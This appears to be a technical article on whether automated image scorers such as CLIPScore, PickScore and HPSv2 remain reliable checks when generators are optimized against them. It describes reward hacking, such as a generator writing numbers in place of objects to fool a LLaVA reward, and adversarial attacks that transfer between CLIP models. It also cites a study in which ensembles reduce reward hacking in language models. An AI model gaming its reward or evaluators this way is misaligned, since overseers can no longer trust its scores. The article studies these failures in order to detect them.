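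Under this model, the gain in quality can be overstated, but quality does not fall, because on average half of each extra point on the target is real. A fall requires a different kind of error. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains an exploit that gives it a target score of 10 even though its quality is −2. All other images follow the model with ρ = 0, and the developer keeps the image with the highest target score.

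| Average for the selected image | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| True quality | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Held-out score, if the exploit doesn't fool it | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Held-out score, if the exploit also earns a 10 there | 1.9 | 7.3 |

A developer who tested both scorers on 1,000 ordinary images would probably never see the exploit, and would find uncorrelated errors whether or not both scorers shared it. Low error correlation on ordinary images therefore does not guarantee that the evaluator will remain reliable after heavy optimization.

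### Do exploits carry over?

Research on adversarial attacks offers indirect evidence here. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) distinguishes changes tailored to one image, which don't carry over to other images, from universal perturbations, where an attacker adds the same pattern to any image. Universal perturbations against CLIP have carried over to other images, tasks and models. Fine-tuning a generator is arguably closer to the universal case, because the generator learns to produce features that raise the score on many prompts. But these attacks aim to make CLIP misread an image, and their success doesn't show how often an inflated CLIPScore stays inflated under a different CLIP checkpoint.

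*Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) measures how often attacks transfer between models in a related problem, telling generated images from real ones. It covers eight detectors, four built on CLIP and four on convolutional networks. Attacks made for one family fooled the other less than 46% of the time at one strength and less than 64% at twice that strength. Transfer varied even among similar detectors, with attacks carrying over well among three of them but not from those three to a fourth.

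For CLIPScore, the most direct measurements come from text-to-3D, where objects optimized on one CLIP checkpoint scored 99.9 on that checkpoint and still scored 78.6 on another. GLIDE's second CLIP model also gave higher scores to the CLIP-guided images that people liked less.

Some exploits don't depend on fine pixel patterns. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO and tested it with a reward based on LLaVA, a vision-language model. LLaVA described each image, and the reward was the similarity between this description and the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

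LLaVA processes images with a CLIP image encoder, so a developer who replaces CLIPScore with a judge like LLaVA gets a different kind of evaluator with much the same backbone (the pretrained network underneath). Both may accept written words in place of objects. An object detector would be a better check on this particular exploit because it would probably find the eight turtles in the LLaVA example regardless of the text above them.

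### Shared backbones

PickScore, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score are all built on CLIP. One would expect them to share many errors, but they don't always move together. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TextCraftor*, fine-tuned the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each of the three and measured all of them on 1,632 prompts:

| Training target | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
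| No fine-tuning | 5.263 | 18.83 | 0.2703 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.521 | 18.96 | 0.2670 |
| PickScore | 5.266 | 19.02 | 0.2641 |
| HPSv2 | 5.451 | 18.92 | 0.2800 |

Training on PickScore lowered HPSv2 by about two-thirds as much as training on HPSv2 raised it. In the DRaFT experiments, training on PickScore had raised HPSv2. Evidently, a shared backbone doesn't determine how optimizing for one scorer affects the other, and HPSv2 can still be a useful check on PickScore. A fall in HPSv2 is more informative than a rise, because the shared backbone could explain a rise.

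Conversely, scorers with different backbones can share the same bias. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) optimized the starting noise of three fast image generators on several scorers, using prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" that don't specify race. They began with noise that already produced a person of a particular race and gender. The table gives the share of non-White subjects who looked White after optimization, averaged over the Asian, Black and Latino groups. The last target is a control that rewards fine detail and has learned nothing from data.

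| Optimization target | Backbone | Changed to White |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 89% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 76% |
| CLIP | – | 36% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 21% |
| Aesthetic Score | CLIP | 20% |
| Fine detail (control) | None | 20% |

HPSv2 and PickScore have the same kind of backbone, yet PickScore is close to the control. ImageReward has a different backbone and comes close to HPSv2. Training data may explain this pattern better than the backbone does. HPSv2 and ImageReward both used recruited annotators and prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection, while PickScore relied on users of a web app. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test this explanation.

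When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender, HPSv2 and ImageReward both ranked White subjects highest, even for prompts with words like "dishonest". ImageReward would therefore be a poor check on whether a generator trained on HPSv2 is drifting toward drawing only White people. ImageReward scores might even rise as the generator stopped drawing anyone else.

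The study classified race by comparing CLIP embeddings with those of photographs of people who reported their own race. This is a weakness because optimization could conceivably shift an embedding without changing the face as much. But when the team minimized HPSv2 instead of maximizing it, only about 25% of the non-White subjects changed to White, so the drift depends on the direction of optimization.

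### Shared web data

CLIP and BLIP both learned from images and captions on the web, which could give them similar biases before anyone fine-tunes them on human choices. The same study found signs of this in prompts about occupations. Scorers tended to give higher scores to images showing the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation in the United States. A second scorer trained on similar data probably won't penalize a generator that exaggerates the pattern.

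However, the scorers do not share every error. Optimizing for PickScore increased sexualized content the most, raising the share of images that a classifier flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. Optimizing for the other scorers increased it less, so they may be more useful as checks for this error, but the study did not use them to score the PickScore-optimized images.

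### Generators that contain CLIP

The generator itself can also depend on CLIP. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into the embeddings that guide the image. If CLIP gives "a cat left of a dog" and "a dog left of a cat" nearly the same embedding, the generator gets little information about which arrangement to draw, and an image of either one will score about the same on CLIPScore. CLIPScore is then least reliable on the prompts where the generator is most likely to fail, even if nobody optimized for it.

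In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) suggest that this overlap is why Stable Diffusion beats real photographs on CLIP R-Precision. They fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on images with more accurate captions, written by a captioning model, and a control copy on the same images with the original web captions. People then marked which images followed their prompts without major deformities.

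| Images | CLIP R-Precision | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 83.54 | – |
| Original Stable Diffusion | 92.78 | 29.3% |
| Fine-tuned on web captions | 91.32 | 33.4% |
| Fine-tuned on better captions | 93.80 | 48.1% |

The original generator scored 9 points above photographs, although people accepted fewer than a third of its images. Better captions then raised the acceptance rate by 19 points and R-Precision by only 1. (The human test used a version trained four times longer, which may account for some of the difference.)

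The shared text encoder is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. As in the comparisons with GANs, photographs may also score lower because they contain things their captions leave out. In one run, Segalis and colleagues fine-tuned only the text encoder, which moved it away from CLIP's original weights, and R-Precision barely changed, at 92.48. If an exact match between the two encoders were important, R-Precision might have dropped more, though the fine-tuning may have been too light to reveal the effect.

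### Ensembles

A natural response to imperfect scorers is to optimize the average of several. Independent errors partly cancel out, but shared ones remain. If K scorers all follow the simple model, with a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the variance of their average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = 1 + \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

The last term shrinks as K grows, while the shared error ρ stays the same. The table shows what happens when selection raises the average of the K targets by 2, assuming that ρ = 0.5 and that the held-out scorer belongs to the same family as the targets.

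| Scorers in the target | Gain in true quality | Gain on the held-out scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| Very many | 1.33 | 2.00 |

The ensemble is a better target because more of its gain is real, but it also makes the held-out check less useful. Averaging removes the errors that a held-out scorer from the same family could have exposed, so with very many scorers, the held-out score shows the whole gain of 2 even though a third of it is error.

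*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary answers could disagree considerably about answers from an optimized language model. Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all members shared some errors.

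There is less evidence of this kind for images. Guiding a 3D object with several CLIP models prevented some adversarial results, but Hong and colleagues found artifacts under every reward they tried, including a combined reward. A developer who builds an ensemble would do well to vary the backbone and training data, and to hold out an evaluator that differs from the ensemble in both.

### When a fall is the evaluator's fault

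Shared errors can also cause false alarms. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to detailed, attractive images. They took 800 short prompts, had language models enrich them with suitable detail, and generated images from both versions with six generators. These are the average scores for three of the generators, with the short prompts first and the enriched ones second:

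| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.367 → 0.338 | 0.333 → 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.188 → −0.078 | 0.719 → 0.687 | 0.982 → 0.967 |
| HPSv2 | 0.267 → 0.264 | 0.272 → 0.271 | 0.279 → 0.278 |
| PickScore | 20.69 → 20.40 | 21.85 → 21.79 | 22.02 → 21.90 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.88 → 6.17 | 6.45 → 6.86 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

The scores from all four evaluators that use the prompt fell on all six generators, while the image-only Aesthetic Score rose. These declines are not independent evidence, because each of the four evaluators started from CLIP or BLIP.

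Ba and colleagues explain the falls by treating the CLIP score as roughly

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t) + I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Here I(t) is the information in the text, I(v;t) is the information that the image and text share, and I(v|t) is whatever else the image contains. Suppose a text has 10 units of information and the image conveys all of them. If the image also contains 10 units of extra detail, the score is 10/√(10 × 20) = 0.71. With 30 extra units, the score is 10/√(10 × 40) = 0.50, although the image matches the text just as well. A penalty for extra detail is plausible in CLIP too, because although it doesn't compute this ratio, it learns to pair images with captions that may leave out most of what the images show.

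Ba and colleagues didn't have people compare the plain and enriched images; they treat certain images as best because of how they were made. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they tested prompts enriched by the same public program that Ba and colleagues used for their first draft. People preferred TextCraftor's images to plain Stable Diffusion's 71.7% of the time and to the enriched-prompt images 81.3% of the time. Those rates put the enriched images about 94 Elo points below the plain ones, which would make the lower automatic scores correct. Ba and colleagues' images may well have been better, because they had a stronger language model remove unsuitable additions, but we can't assume that a drop in score after enrichment is a false alarm.

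Ba and colleagues trained generators on their own scorers, and ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. The version trained on the team's image-only preference score beat the original generator 70.9% of the time. That version also scored higher on CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, although its CLIP score rose only from 0.340 to 0.342. At least in this case, the older scorers did not give lower scores to the generator that people preferred.

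If CLIP does penalize detail, a generator trained on CLIPScore may raise its score by leaving detail out, and a second evaluator with the same bias would also score those images higher. The bias could also cause a false alarm for a generator trained on aesthetics, which may add detail that people like and lose CLIPScore as a result.

Ba and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo directly on CLIP. Its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13, and the share of images that correctly showed two requested objects fell from 87% to 4%. A bias against extra detail can't explain a drop that large on GenEval.

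### Putting the check into the loss

An evaluator also loses its independence when a developer uses it to fix the problem it revealed. TextCraftor is a clear example. Training on the Aesthetic Score or PickScore alone gave high scores, but the generator lost its range and drifted toward one kind of image that the scorer favored. Li and colleagues therefore added CLIP similarity to the training loss:

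$$L = -\sum_i \gamma_i R_i - \gamma_{\text{CLIP}} \cos\big(f(\hat{x}),\, g(p)\big)$$

where the $R_i$ are the other scores, the γ are weights, and the last term compares the generated image $\hat{x}$ with the prompt p. With this term, training no longer collapsed on any of the three scorers.

Adding a CLIP term to TextCraftor's training objective is a good use of CLIP, but it means a high CLIPScore is no longer evidence that the images follow their prompts. The generator could have learned to satisfy the added term without matching the prompt any better. The term also uses g, the text encoder that Li and colleagues were training, so the cosine can rise when the prompt's embedding moves toward the image's, even if the image stays the same.

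The version trained on all the rewards had a similar problem with its other metrics, because the Aesthetic Score, PickScore and HPSv2 in the main table were all training targets. Only the human comparison is independent evidence. Its 71.7% win rate over the original generator covers 1,632 prompts, so chance can't explain it.

### Taking CLIP out of training

The opposite approach is to remove the suspect scorer from training and measure how much of the gain remains. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (Ye, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with StruPO, which learns to rewrite prompts while the image generator stays fixed. Its main reward is structural and uses GLIP, an object detector that accepts text queries, to check for each requested object, and BLIP to check the relations between them. The standard system uses CLIP for the text encoder, a reward for overall similarity, and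 the aesthetic reward.

The team retrained the system with some or all of these removed. The structural score averages the percentages of objects and relations found. TIFA and Gemini answer questions about whether the image fits the prompt, and neither was used in training. Promptist is an earlier prompt rewriter, included for comparison.

| Version | Structural score | TIFA | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
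| Promptist | 75.40 | 0.736 | 79.5 |
| StruPO, standard | 80.74 | 0.789 | 82.4 |
| Without the CLIP similarity reward | 80.4 | 0.785 | 82.1 |
| T5 text encoder instead of CLIP's | 80.6 | 0.794 | 82.5 |
| No CLIP anywhere in training | 79.8 | 0.781 | 81.7 |

When trained without any CLIP component, StruPO lost just under 1 point of its structural score and kept 4.4 points of its 5.3-point lead over Promptist. It also kept about 85% of its lead on TIFA and 76% on Gemini. If the gains had come mainly from exploiting CLIP, most of them should have disappeared. Retraining takes more compute than calculating another score, but it directly tests whether the improvement depends on CLIP, and it lets CLIPScore serve again as a held-out metric.

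The structural score is the weakest of the three checks. It uses GLIP and BLIP, the same models that supplied the reward, so any of their errors that the rewriter learned to exploit would still raise the score. TIFA and Gemini provide better evidence because they are separate from those models.

Ye and colleagues also had to replace the CLIP-based aesthetic reward, and they chose ImageReward. This means ImageReward can't be an independent evaluator for the CLIP-free version, although it had been one of several for the standard system. The CLIP-free version also still depended on CLIP indirectly, because the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which encodes every rewritten prompt with CLIP's text encoder.
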